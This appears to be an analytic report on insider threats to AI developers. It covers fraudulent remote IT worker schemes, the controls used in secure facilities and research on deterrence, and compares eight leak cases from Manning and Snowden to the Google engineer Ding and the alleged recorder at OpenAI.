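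The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, gives the fullest account of a case with a link to AI. Between about 2021 and October 2024, Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and others used the identities of more than 80 people in the United States to get jobs at more than 100 companies, including many of the largest. The scheme brought in more than $5 million for the North Korean government and cost the victims at least $3 million. Kejia Wang supervised at least five helpers, who together hosted hundreds of company computers at home. Kejia Wang was sentenced to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months.

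One victim was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between 19 January and 2 April 2024, an accomplice abroad remotely accessed the contractor's laptop and took technical data, some of it marked as subject to US arms export controls. The files were not model weights, but the theft shows that a scheme built to collect wages can also expose controlled military information.

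The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, from May 2026, covers two operations, run by Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, that affected nearly 70 companies. By then, courts had sentenced eight laptop farm operators in five months. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* concerns Oleksandr Didenko, who sold stolen identities that North Korean workers used to get jobs at 40 US companies. Fortune (2025) reported on a woman named Chapman, who ran a laptop farm at home in what authorities called one of the largest such conspiracies the department had charged. The company totals may overlap, since one company can hire several impostors, and they include only schemes that investigators found.

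Standard remote-work controls do little against an impostor, because the impostor has a real account. A hardware login key can stay plugged into the laptop at the farm, where the helper touches it when asked. A view-only remote desktop appears on the same laptop's screen, which the worker can see from abroad. Blocking unapproved programs on a managed laptop works better, since Knoot and Prince both relied on installing remote desktop software. But the Wangs' operation also used keyboard-video-mouse switches, which plug into a computer and pass its screen and controls over a network. Such a switch can look like an ordinary monitor and keyboard to the laptop, so software rules may miss it.

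Hosting is also cheap. Knoot received $15,100 for his help, about 6 percent of the more than $250,000 that companies paid the workers. RAND's third class of attacker, which includes industrial spies, can spend up to $1 million on a single operation, so the price of a US address would not deter such an attacker.

An impostor probably has more trouble getting hired as a senior AI researcher than as a general IT worker, because researchers often have publications, as well as supervisors and former colleagues who know their faces. Contractors and administrators get less scrutiny. Prince's company supplied supposedly certified IT workers to US firms, so the client might see only the supplier's assurance. An AI developer that checks its researchers carefully but takes administrators from such a supplier could let an impostor into the jobs with the most control over the weights.

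### One meeting or daily attendance

Requiring every new employee to appear once in person would have made most of these schemes much harder, because the workers were abroad and the companies shipped laptops to people they had not met. An employer could ask each recruit to come to an office, show identity documents and collect the laptop and login key. *Managing Insider Threats and Fake Remote Worker Risks* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, recommends in-person contact where feasible during hiring, onboarding or later employment. It also lists repeated absence from in-person meetings as a warning sign.

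A single meeting does not prove who does the work afterwards. A helper could attend in the worker's place, using forged documents with the helper's own photograph, and then take the laptop back to the farm. Later visits would catch this only if they checked more than the person's face, for example through a day of technical work with the team. The table compares three levels of checking, and its entries are judgements based on how the schemes work.

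| Who does the work | One meeting at hiring | Working visits every few months | Daily work on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker abroad with a stolen identity and no stand-in | Stops nearly all | Stops nearly all | Stops nearly all |
| A worker abroad whose helper attends in person | Little effect | Likely to expose a helper who lacks the skills | Stops nearly all |
| A genuine employee who secretly passes the job to someone else | No effect | Some chance of exposure | Stops nearly all |
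| A spy hired under a real name | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

Daily attendance adds the most in the two middle rows, where someone must keep up a deception after hiring. A state that badly wanted an AI company's secrets might invest in a skilled stand-in, but it could also send a qualified agent under a real name. For the remote worker who never appears, the meeting provides nearly all the benefit and requires only one trip. A company could add the working visits for administrators and others with unusual access, and still let them work from an approved office far from headquarters.

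## What supervision, device control and exit checks do inside a site

Daily attendance shows an employer who is doing the work, but it does little to stop a genuine employee from stealing. Stopping theft depends on the controls inside the building. People tend to credit all of these controls to "presence", which covers three separate effects. Prevention makes a theft impossible or much harder, even when nobody is paying attention. Detection alerts the company to a theft, sometimes in time to stop it. Deterrence leads people to decide against stealing because they expect to be caught.

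A workstation that cannot write to a portable drive works equally well against a disgruntled employee and a trained spy, while a camera may deter the employee and make no difference to the spy. Detection is less useful for AI secrets than for most property, because a company cannot recover an idea or a file once someone has passed it on. It is still more useful inside a building than over a network, because a thief on site has to carry the copy out, which gives the company time and a place to intervene. A theft over the internet is complete when the copying ends.

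Following an imaginary researcher through a day in a secure facility helps separate the three effects. The facility is a composite, with most of its controls taken from the two strictest levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe and from the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues.

### Arriving

The researcher enters through a vestibule, a small space between two sets of interlocking doors. The system confirms the researcher's identity by at least two methods, such as a badge and a fingerprint, and sensors check that nobody else has entered with them. Thiergart and colleagues require vestibules at every entrance to the protected area, to stop people from following an authorised person in or sharing credentials.

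The badge reader on an ordinary office door identifies only the badge, so anyone who borrows or finds one can get in. The entry log then records the wrong person, which makes the unauthorized entry harder to detect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend biometric checks for high-risk areas partly so that investigators can establish exactly who entered and when.

The doors don't stop an authorised person with bad intentions. The company also has to let in people it has not fully vetted, such as repair technicians. In the SL5 draft, even staff in the second-highest of five vetting tiers need a continuous escort from the highest tier, and the company logs everything they do. An escort can see a technician open a machine but may not know whether the repair required it.

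### Leaving the phone outside

Before going further, the researcher puts their phone and watch in a locker. This is probably the most valuable control in the building for protecting research ideas. Without a camera, the researcher has to rely on memory or handwriting. Few people could memorise the large training pipeline from the earlier example, though many could remember a technique that fits on one screen.

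Lockers prevent photography only if people use them. If the site relies on trust, nothing stops someone from keeping a second phone in a pocket. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore combine the phone ban with physical screening, and they also recommend sensors that detect unexpected radio signals. A hidden transmitter is hard to pick out in an office with hundreds of other signals, so the sensors are more useful where phones and Wi-Fi are banned and any signal is worth investigating.

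Exceptions weaken the ban, and some are unavoidable. *Reimagining the SCIF Life* (2023), a paper from INSA, a US alliance of intelligence and national security organisations, describes the process for registering medical devices such as hearing aids as convoluted and often inconsistent between agencies and buildings. Some sites did not know their own policy and gave staff wrong information, and rules on fitness trackers also varied between buildings. INSA was concerned about the burden on employees, some of whom may decline to visit a site to avoid the process. But the confusion also weakens security, because guards cannot reliably enforce a rule they do not know.

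### At the workstation

The researcher works at a fixed workstation with no usable ports, on a network with no outside connection. This setup prevents the researcher from copying files to a drive or uploading them to a website, whether or not anyone is watching. It matters most for weights, which a thief could otherwise copy to a portable drive.

Isolation is hard to keep complete because people have legitimate reasons to move data. According to INSA, research and development staff persistently need to transfer material from unclassified to secure networks, and the process is inefficient. Each approved route is an opening in the isolation, and the people who run it have powers that researchers lack. So do the people who install software, repair machines and enable ports when the work requires it. Isolating the workstations therefore concentrates trust in a few administrators.

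The system also records which files the researcher opens. This log doesn't prevent theft, so its value depends on whether someone notices a problem in time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend software that learns each person's normal behaviour and raises an alert when it changes, for example when someone enters an area of research for the first time. That should work well against a researcher who starts collecting other teams' files, but poorly against one who steals only files they already read for their job, because their behaviour doesn't change.

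Other records, such as watermarks, help only after a leak. A company can also give different people slightly altered versions of a training recipe, so that a leaked copy identifies the person or team it came from. This may deter a thief who knows about the practice, but it cannot make a leaked recipe secret again.

Logs are less reliable for monitoring administrators, who may be able to change them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest writing the most important records to media that nobody can overwrite. They also recommend compulsory holidays and rotating duties for staff with high privileges. When someone else takes over an administrator's work, they may find accounts or transfers that make no sense.

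### Working beside a colleague

Two-person rules take two forms. The first requires two people to approve an action. If the system splits a cryptographic key between them, neither can carry out the action alone, which prevents theft by a single person. Thiergart and colleagues want this kind of technical enforcement for operations on the weights. The second form, which the SL5 draft also requires, is to have two authorised people in the room at all times. This mainly detects and deters theft, because the second person is a witness and cannot physically block what happens on the other's screen.

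Approval fails when the second person agrees without understanding the request. Reviewing a colleague's code properly can take as long as writing it, and someone who receives dozens of requests a day will be tempted to approve them without checking. A witness fails more easily, because the researcher's colleague has their own work to do and will spend most of the day looking at another screen. Even a witness who notices something odd may say nothing, because the researcher is senior, or a friend, or seems likely to have a good explanation.

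A simple calculation with invented figures shows why inattention matters more than conspiracy. Suppose that the researcher has a one in 1,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, and the colleague has the same chance of being corrupt. If the two chances are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is one in a million. But if an honest colleague would miss or ignore the theft one time in five, the chance of a successful theft is about one in 5,000. A theft is therefore 200 times as likely to succeed because an honest colleague missed or ignored it as because the colleague was corrupt.

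The chances are probably not independent. A recruiter who knows about the rule can approach both members of a pair, and a corrupt employee can choose a moment when a sympathetic colleague is on duty. In the TSMC case, a former engineer found two serving engineers willing to help. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce US government guidance that suggests rotating the people who approve sensitive actions to make collusion harder. Rotation also breaks up pairs who have stopped checking each other, though it may bring in people who know less about the work.

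Colleagues can also notice trouble long before a theft. The same guidance refers to compelling evidence that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with co-workers often precede some types of insider crime. A manager who sees the researcher every day may spot the change sooner than one who sees them on a weekly call, though this is as true in an ordinary office as in a secure facility. The benefit also depends on the manager passing the concern to someone who can combine it with other information. Daily contact is unlikely to expose a planted agent, who has every reason to appear content.

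### Leaving

At the end of the day, the researcher passes through an exit check. In the strictest arrangements that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, staff may inspect bags and clothing or use walk-through detectors, and how thoroughly they check depends on how sensitive the area is. Visitors go through the check too. It is the main control on paper documents, which restrictions on computer ports don't affect, and it can also catch hardware that other controls have missed.

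Searching everyone thoroughly takes time, so a site may choose people at random. If guards search one departure in 20, someone who carries out material once has a 5 percent chance of being searched, and someone who does it 20 times has a 64 percent chance of being searched at least once. So random searches are much better at stopping a person who removes a large collection in pieces than one who needs a single page. The calculation assumes that guards choose at random and search properly. If they wave through executives, familiar faces or people in a hurry, some bags will never be searched.

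A search cannot find a compact technique that the researcher remembers, and compartments cannot help with ideas that the researcher needs for the job.

The facility also has to protect material left on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that staff lock away notebooks and printed material, and that security staff check desks and devices at random, since software cannot detect a document left on a table. After hours, when there are no colleagues around to notice an intruder, motion sensors are used instead. The SL5 draft follows US government rules that allow guards five minutes to respond to an alarm if protected material is out in the room, or 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. A five-minute response is fast enough to interrupt someone copying the whole example file to a portable drive, which takes nearly 18 minutes. Someone copying the 66-gigabyte slice would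 finish before the guards arrived, and the guards would have to stop them on the way out. Such alarms can supplement encryption and locked machines but are a poor substitute for them.

### How much being watched deters

Few of these controls physically stop a trusted person who has decided to steal an idea, so much of the case for on-site work depends on deterrence. No experiment measures how much the presence of colleagues deters the theft of AI secrets, and none is likely to, because such thefts are rare and companies hide them. The closest evidence comes from research on crime prevention and on employee theft in other kinds of work.

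Research on crime consistently finds that the chance of being caught matters more than the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls that chance a "vastly more powerful deterrent". Long prison sentences add little, partly because criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), the social psychologist Tyler concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment has the most influence, but reports that researchers consider deterrence a costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance. Other approaches can work as well or better for less money.

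Studies of security cameras give a rough measure of what surveillance achieves. SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018) reports on a review of 76 studies in which cameras reduced crime by 13 percent on average. A 2009 review, tabulated in Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places, 2nd Ed*, found that cameras cut crime by 51 percent in car parks but had only small, statistically insignificant effects in other settings. In the 2019 version of the 76-study review, actively monitored systems reduced crime, while passive ones had no measurable effect.

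These studies concern strangers in public places, who can often go elsewhere, and the offences are very unlike espionage. The difference between active and passive cameras probably applies to company sites better than the percentages do. If a company records its researchers but nobody reviews the recordings, staff will eventually notice.

The best evidence from a workplace concerns restaurant staff. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in 38 US states that installed software to identify theft by individual servers, such as cancelling a sale after pocketing the customer's cash. The software sent managers a weekly report of the most blatant cases. The installation team's schedule, rather than the level of theft, determined when each restaurant got the software, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had it with those still waiting for it.

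Identifiable theft fell by 22 percent, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, perhaps because servers gradually learned that managers could now see what they did. Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour. Known thieves were more likely to leave, apparently by choice, since departures rarely followed soon after a report. The study measured only theft that the software recognised, so it may have missed servers who switched to other methods.

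The servers had been stealing even though they worked on site, in rooms full of colleagues, managers and customers. Their behavior changed because a record tied each theft to a name and reached someone with authority. This counts against the idea that people behave honestly simply because others are nearby. It also suggests that a company could get much of the deterrent effect from the logs on its computer servers, wherever its staff work.

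People also respond differently to monitoring. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment at a telephone call centre that varied how closely the employer monitored staff. A significant fraction were "rational cheaters", who cut corners when they expected to gain more than they would lose. Pierce and colleagues, describing the same experiment, note that a higher risk of audit led some workers to make fewer false reports of donations. The others were evidently either honest without the audits or not deterred by them.

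Feeling observed may have little effect on behaviour. *No effect of 'watching eyes'* reports an experiment in which 355 participants decided how much money to give away. People in the public condition felt more observed but gave no more than the others, and pictures of eyes made no difference either. The experiment measured generosity, however, and the paper mentions an analysis of other studies, which found that images of eyes can reduce bad behaviour. The effect looks too uncertain to build a security policy on.

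Based on these studies, a reasonable guess is that being watched reduces petty or opportunistic misconduct by 10 to 25 percent when someone reviews the evidence. The effect on espionage could be larger or smaller. A planted agent is trained and expects to take risks, but loses years of preparation if caught. An employee who leaks out of belief may not mind being identified. In the earlier invented example, insiders accounted for three of ten yearly thefts per 10,000 people. If being watched cut insider thefts by 22 percent, the total would fall from ten to about 9.3. If insiders accounted for six of the ten, it would fall to about 8.7.

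### An attendance rule is a different measure

An ordinary office, where people keep their phones and take laptops home, has almost none of the controls that the imaginary researcher faced. An attendance rule therefore makes the company somewhat surer of who is doing the work and gives colleagues some chance to notice suspicious behavior. Unless the company also closes its network to outside connections, the rule affects insiders almost entirely by deterring them, and the evidence suggests that this effect is modest.

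A secure facility adds prevention. Its controls depend on one another, so a company that adopts half of them cannot expect half of the protection. A phone ban achieves little if staff may take their laptops home, and sealed ports achieve little if anyone can print a document and walk out with it. Ordering researchers back to an open-plan office brings a company little closer to having a secure facility.

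When a researcher works through a monitored, view-only remote desktop, every file they open crosses a connection that the company controls and can record, limit or cut off. The table compares this arrangement with the office and the secure facility. Its entries are judgements that assume each arrangement works as intended.

| What an authorised person might do | Ordinary office with laptops and phones | Secure facility | View-only session from home |
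|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the screen | A colleague may notice | Phone ban and screening prevent most attempts | Nobody is there to notice |
| Copy files to a drive or website | Depends on how the company configures the laptop | No usable ports or outside connection | Files stay on the server |
| Carry out printed documents | Little to stop it | Exit search may find them | No documents to carry if the company blocks printing |
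| Read files unrelated to the job | Logged if the files are on a server | Logged, and may need a second person's approval | Logged |
| Discuss secrets with a colleague from another team | No record | Team separation limits it | Recorded if they use company systems |
| Remember a short technique | No protection | No protection | No protection |

A view-only remote session protects better against file copying than an office where code sits on laptops, but worse against someone photographing the screen. The office could adopt the same view-only system, and the logs would then be identical in both places. The office cannot easily record work done away from a computer, such as a conversation over lunch or a diagram on a whiteboard. Remote staff have more of these exchanges through chat and video calls, which a company can log, though they can also use a private phone.

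The record of a remote session shows only what reached the researcher's screen. It can't show who else is in the room or whether the person at the keyboard is the person who was hired, as the laptop farms demonstrated. Someone sitting nearby can see those things, but probably can't tell from across a desk whether the researcher should be reading the file on the screen.

A company could combine on-site device control with remote access in a small approved office where staff leave their phones outside and work through the same logged sessions. This would address the largest gap in the remote arrangement, that staff can photograph their screens, without moving anyone to headquarters. The company would still need people to enforce the phone rule and read the logs.

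## Major leaks by insiders who worked on site

The US government has run guarded rooms with restricted computers for decades, and several of its most damaging known leaks came from people who worked inside them. Six of those cases follow, along with two from AI companies. The important facts in each case are what access the person had, how the material left, which control was missing or failed, and how investigators identified the person. These cases are public only because someone exposed them, so they show how on-site thefts happen but not how often.

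### Files copied to discs and drives

In late 2009 the US Army posted Chelsea Manning, a junior intelligence analyst, to a base east of Baghdad. She worked in a SCIF, at computers connected to the government's classified networks. Her login gave her access to databases that had little to do with her job, including an archive of more than 250,000 State Department cables. She used a free program to download the cables in bulk.

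Manning told Adrian Lamo, a hacker she had contacted online, that she brought in a rewritable CD labelled as pop music, erased the songs and copied the files onto it. At her court martial she said she copied the discs to her own laptop and, while on leave, took reports on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to the United States on a memory card. She used a bookshop's Wi-Fi to send them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents.

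Soldiers testified that people in the room routinely played music and films on the classified computers, so a CD aroused no suspicion. The computers could write to discs, and nobody checked the discs people took out. Manning's supervisors also saw the kind of warning signs that daily contact is supposed to reveal. She overturned a table during a counselling session in December 2009, but kept her access until she struck a colleague in May 2010.

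Nobody at the base noticed the copying. Lamo passed the conversations to the authorities, who arrested Manning the same month. A military judge sentenced her to 35 years in 2013, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017. After the leak, the Defense Department disabled writing to removable media on most of its Secret-level network computers.

Edward Snowden had much wider access. He was a contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii and worked there mostly as a systems administrator, a job that gives access to files ordinary staff cannot open. The House of Representatives' intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, a figure he disputes. The committee also accused him of misleading colleagues to get their login details, which he denies.

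In his memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), Snowden wrote that he copied documents on old desktop computers, which he claimed to need for compatibility tests. He wrote that he then moved the files to tiny memory cards and carried the cards past the guards in a sock, in his cheek or under a sticker on a Rubik's Cube. His word is the only evidence for the details of how he got the cards out, but they are plausible because only an unusually thorough search would find a card the size of a fingernail.

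The NSA had software meant to flag suspicious activity by insiders but had not installed it at the Hawaii site. Officials told reporters in 2013 that the site's network lacked the capacity to run it. Snowden told his managers that he needed medical leave, flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and named himself publicly on 9 June. US prosecutors charged him, but he settled in Russia and has never stood trial.

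The NSA's director then announced a two-person rule for systems administrators. But when the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed the agency's reforms in 2016, three years after the leak, the NSA had still not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number who could move data on removable media.

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) on a network with no internet connection. After he fell out with colleagues and misused his administrator rights, the agency withdrew those rights but left him a way to regain them. According to prosecutors, he did so on 20 April 2016 by rolling a server back to a copy saved before the change. He then copied backups of the tools, reversed the rollback and deleted logs of what he had done.

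Schulte almost certainly took the copy out on a drive or disc, since the network had no outside connection, but the public evidence does not show how he got it past the guards. A CIA task force estimated in 2017 that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The 1.05-terabyte weights file from the earlier examples falls within that range, so an air gap alone would not have protected it.

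The task force found that staff shared administrator passwords, that there were no effective controls on removable media, and that no one monitored what users did on that network. The CIA discovered the theft only in March 2017, nearly a year after it happened, when WikiLeaks began to publish the tools. The task force warned that if a foreign state had taken the tools and not published them, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

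After publication, investigators narrowed their search to the few people who could access the backups, and they reconstructed Schulte's actions from traces he had failed to delete. In 2020 a jury could not agree on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered possession of child sexual abuse images.

### Papers taken home

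Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. He had a top-secret clearance because the systems he looked after carried top-secret material, but he didn't need to read it. The Air Force inspector general found in 2023 that the unit had encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the network mattered, which blurred the line between maintaining the systems and needing to know what was on them.

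From 2022 Teixeira posted classified information on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. At first he typed out the text of documents. An online acquaintance told the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that Teixeira became afraid of being caught transcribing at work, so he started taking printed documents home and photographing them. The presence of colleagues thus pushed him towards a method that revealed more. The photographs showed maps, charts and classification markings, which made the leaks easier to believe.

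The inspector general found that nobody controlled or monitored printing. On night shifts, one member of a three-person crew could be alone in the secure area for long periods. In September 2022 a colleague saw Teixeira take notes on classified material and pocket them, and the next month a supervisor ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. In January 2023 someone again saw him reading material unrelated to his job. A few members of the unit knew enough to report him to security officials but did not. The inspector general concluded that a report from any one of them would probably have ended the leak months earlier.

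Members of Teixeira's group reposted the photographs on other Discord servers starting around the end of February 2023, and in April the images reached Twitter and Telegram and became news. Discord gave the FBI billing records with his name and address, and government logs showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents. Agents arrested him within days. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in November 2024. The Air Force disciplined 15 other people.

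Nghia Hoang Pho developed software for the NSA unit that breaks into foreign computer networks. Between 2010 and 2015 he repeatedly took classified material home, on paper and in digital form. Pho told the court that he had wanted to work in the evenings to improve his performance ratings. Prosecutors did not accuse him of giving the material to anyone. The public record does not show how he got it out of the building. He did this for five years, which suggests that exit checks were rare, lax or easy to evade.

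Pho kept the files on a home computer that ran antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. Newspapers reported in 2017 that Russian intelligence had used the software to obtain NSA hacking tools. Kaspersky said its software had flagged the tools as malicious and uploaded them automatically, and that the company had then deleted them. According to the same press reports, Israeli intelligence saw the material inside Kaspersky's network and warned the United States. The Justice Department has not said how investigators found Pho. A judge sentenced him to five and a half years in 2018.

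Pho's case shows a risk of requiring researchers to work only on site. He had no approved way to work from home, so he made his own, which was far less safe than a managed laptop and a view-only session would have been. The NSA had good reasons not to offer either for work on hacking tools. AI researchers often work late and compete for recognition, and some would be tempted to do what Pho did. A company that bans remote work therefore has to check what people carry out of the building more carefully than before.

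### Secrets carried in memory

Ana Montes had already agreed to spy for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, in 1985. She had applied under her own name, with real qualifications. She became the agency's leading analyst on Cuba, which gave her good reason to read the material she stole.

According to the FBI, Ana Montes memorised what she read at work rather than removing documents. In the evening she typed it up on a laptop at home, and she passed encrypted discs to her Cuban handlers, often over lunch in Washington restaurants. She received instructions by shortwave radio. Exit searches, phone bans and sealed ports would not have stopped her.

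The checks on Montes's trustworthiness failed. She passed a polygraph examination in 1994. In 1996 a colleague who distrusted her reported his concerns to a security officer, Scott Carmichael, who interviewed her but found too little to pursue. In 2000 Carmichael heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in the government and recognised that the few known details fitted Montes. Agents then followed her, secretly searched her home and copied her laptop's hard drive. They arrested her in September 2001, after 16 years of spying. She pleaded guilty, received a 25-year sentence and left prison in 2023.

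Memorising is a slow way to steal a large amount of code. If someone could memorise one full screen of text, 2,500 bytes, every working day, they would memorise 625 kilobytes in 250 days. The large training pipeline in the earlier example would take four years, by which time it would probably be obsolete, though the short technique would take one evening. Remembering code exactly is also much harder than remembering the gist of a report.

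### A Google engineer and a borrowed badge

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had legitimate access to documents about the supercomputers that train its AI models. The secrets at issue concerned this infrastructure, not model weights. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), he took material on Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a custom networking card.

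When the US Department of Justice charged Ding in 2024, it said he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account over about a year from May 2022, or roughly ten a week. Prosecutors later alleged more than 1,000 files. According to the indictment, Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those from Google's network. Each step resembled ordinary office work, and Google did not notice at the time.

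Google then expected most of its staff in the office about three days a week, so Ding may have made some of the uploads from home. An on-site-only rule would not have blocked his method, because he used the same laptop and company network in both places. An isolated network or a laptop that could not send files to personal accounts would have blocked it.

Ding had meanwhile become involved with Rongshu, a Chinese company that offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he hid a trip to China to promote Zhisuan by having an intern scan his ID card at Google several times, so that he seemed to be working from his office.

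A company that used badge scans to check compliance with an on-site-only rule would have counted Ding as present. Blocking off-site connections to the network would have shut out a laptop in China. Even without an on-site-only rule, software that compared badge scans with laptop locations could have flagged an employee whose badge was in California and whose laptop was in China.

Google got its first alert in December 2023, when Ding tried to upload more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told the company's investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. According to prosecutors, he then downloaded the files he had taken earlier onto his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event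 in Beijing. Google searched his past network activity only after that, and found the year of uploads. Camera footage from the building's entrance confirmed that somebody else had been using his badge.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage counts in August, ruling that the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, in the relevant period, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

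The seven trade-secret convictions stand. Each carries a maximum of ten years in prison, but on 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Chhabria also fined him $25,000, according to Business Today, or $2,500, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Chhabria considered the theft feeble, but Google, which has some of the best security engineers in the world, did not notice it for more than a year.

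### A recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of hiding an audio recorder in one of the company's executive conference rooms in San Francisco. The charge is unproven, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Nobody has established that a foreign government directed him.

Alfozan, a Saudi national with permanent residence in the United States, joined OpenAI in July 2025. In the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors say that he had no authority to enter the room or take part in meetings there, which often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. The other seven had legitimate access to most or all of what they took, whereas his job allegedly gave him only a way into the building.

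OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it was designed to evade detection. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors described a small circuit board with a microphone and a detachable camera sensor, a model Amazon listed for $24. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the alleged sophistication was in the software. Prosecutors say someone used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask about speech-triggered recording, Wi-Fi and encryption.

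The board costs a small fraction of the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for its weakest class of attacker. An outsider could buy the same board but would have to get it into the room.

It is less clear what information, if any, left the building. OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. In November prosecutors said they had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, centinaia di audio sul PC dell'ex ingegnere arrestato* reports that the files were on his personal computer and that the meetings took place in September. The hidden recorder was planted only around 28 September, so at least some of the recordings probably came from another device or an earlier placement. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

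The room had no camera when someone planted the recorder. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, but that rule did not physically keep others out, and Alfozan allegedly got in at least once. The television had a working USB port that could power the recorder for as long as it stayed there. In the strictest kind of secure facility, staff screening might have found the recorder on its way in, and sensors might have detected its Wi-Fi signal.

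Other cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He had also used an internal tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI said its own AI models helped it work out where the device had come from and which employee had planted it. The company then put a camera in the room. ANI reports that Alfozan entered on 5 October and inspected the area around the television. Later that day, staff opened a bag he had left unattended in another room and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder.

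The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Ten days later a judge refused bail, citing a significant risk that he would not return to court. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* lists the prosecutors' evidence. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October and was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. His wife and baby flew out the day after his arrest, on tickets a Saudi military official had paid for. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. His lawyers answered that he had booked the trip in advance and had an interview for US citizenship in November.

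The suggestion of espionage has since weakened. In mid-November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. According to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*, the judge said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, which is hard to reconcile with what prosecutors had said a week earlier. Alfozan is still charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The trial should begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

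An employee who had only worked remotely could not have planted this recorder. They might record a video call, but only one they could join. An on-site-only rule puts more staff near the rooms where executives talk, so a company that adopts one needs stronger locks and regular searches inside the building.

### The eight cases compared

| Person | Access | How the material left | Control that was missing or failed | How investigators identified the person |
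|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | Army analyst in a SCIF | Rewritable CDs | Working disc writers, no check on discs | An online confidant reported her |
| Snowden | NSA contractor and systems administrator | Memory cards, by his own account | No insider-monitoring software at the site | He named himself |
| Schulte | CIA programmer with former administrator rights | Probably a drive or disc | Incomplete removal of rights, no effective media controls | WikiLeaks published the tools, and traces on the network led to him |
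| Teixeira | Network technician with top-secret clearance | Transcripts, then printed documents | Unmonitored printing, colleagues who did not report him | Photographs spread online, and Discord's records named him |
| Pho | NSA software developer | Paper and digital files, over five years | Apparently weak exit checks | Not public |
| Montes | Senior analyst, already a Cuban agent | Memory | Vetting and a polygraph | A security officer matched her to FBI intelligence |
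| Ding | Google engineer | Uploads to a personal cloud account | No block on uploads, a badge that anyone could use | Upload alert and investor event, with camera footage confirming the badge deception |
| Alfozan (charges unproven) | OpenAI engineer with no right to enter the room | Unclear; prosecutors cite recordings on his own device | No camera in the room, an ineffective restriction on entry | Staff found the recorder, then a camera and a bag pointed to him |

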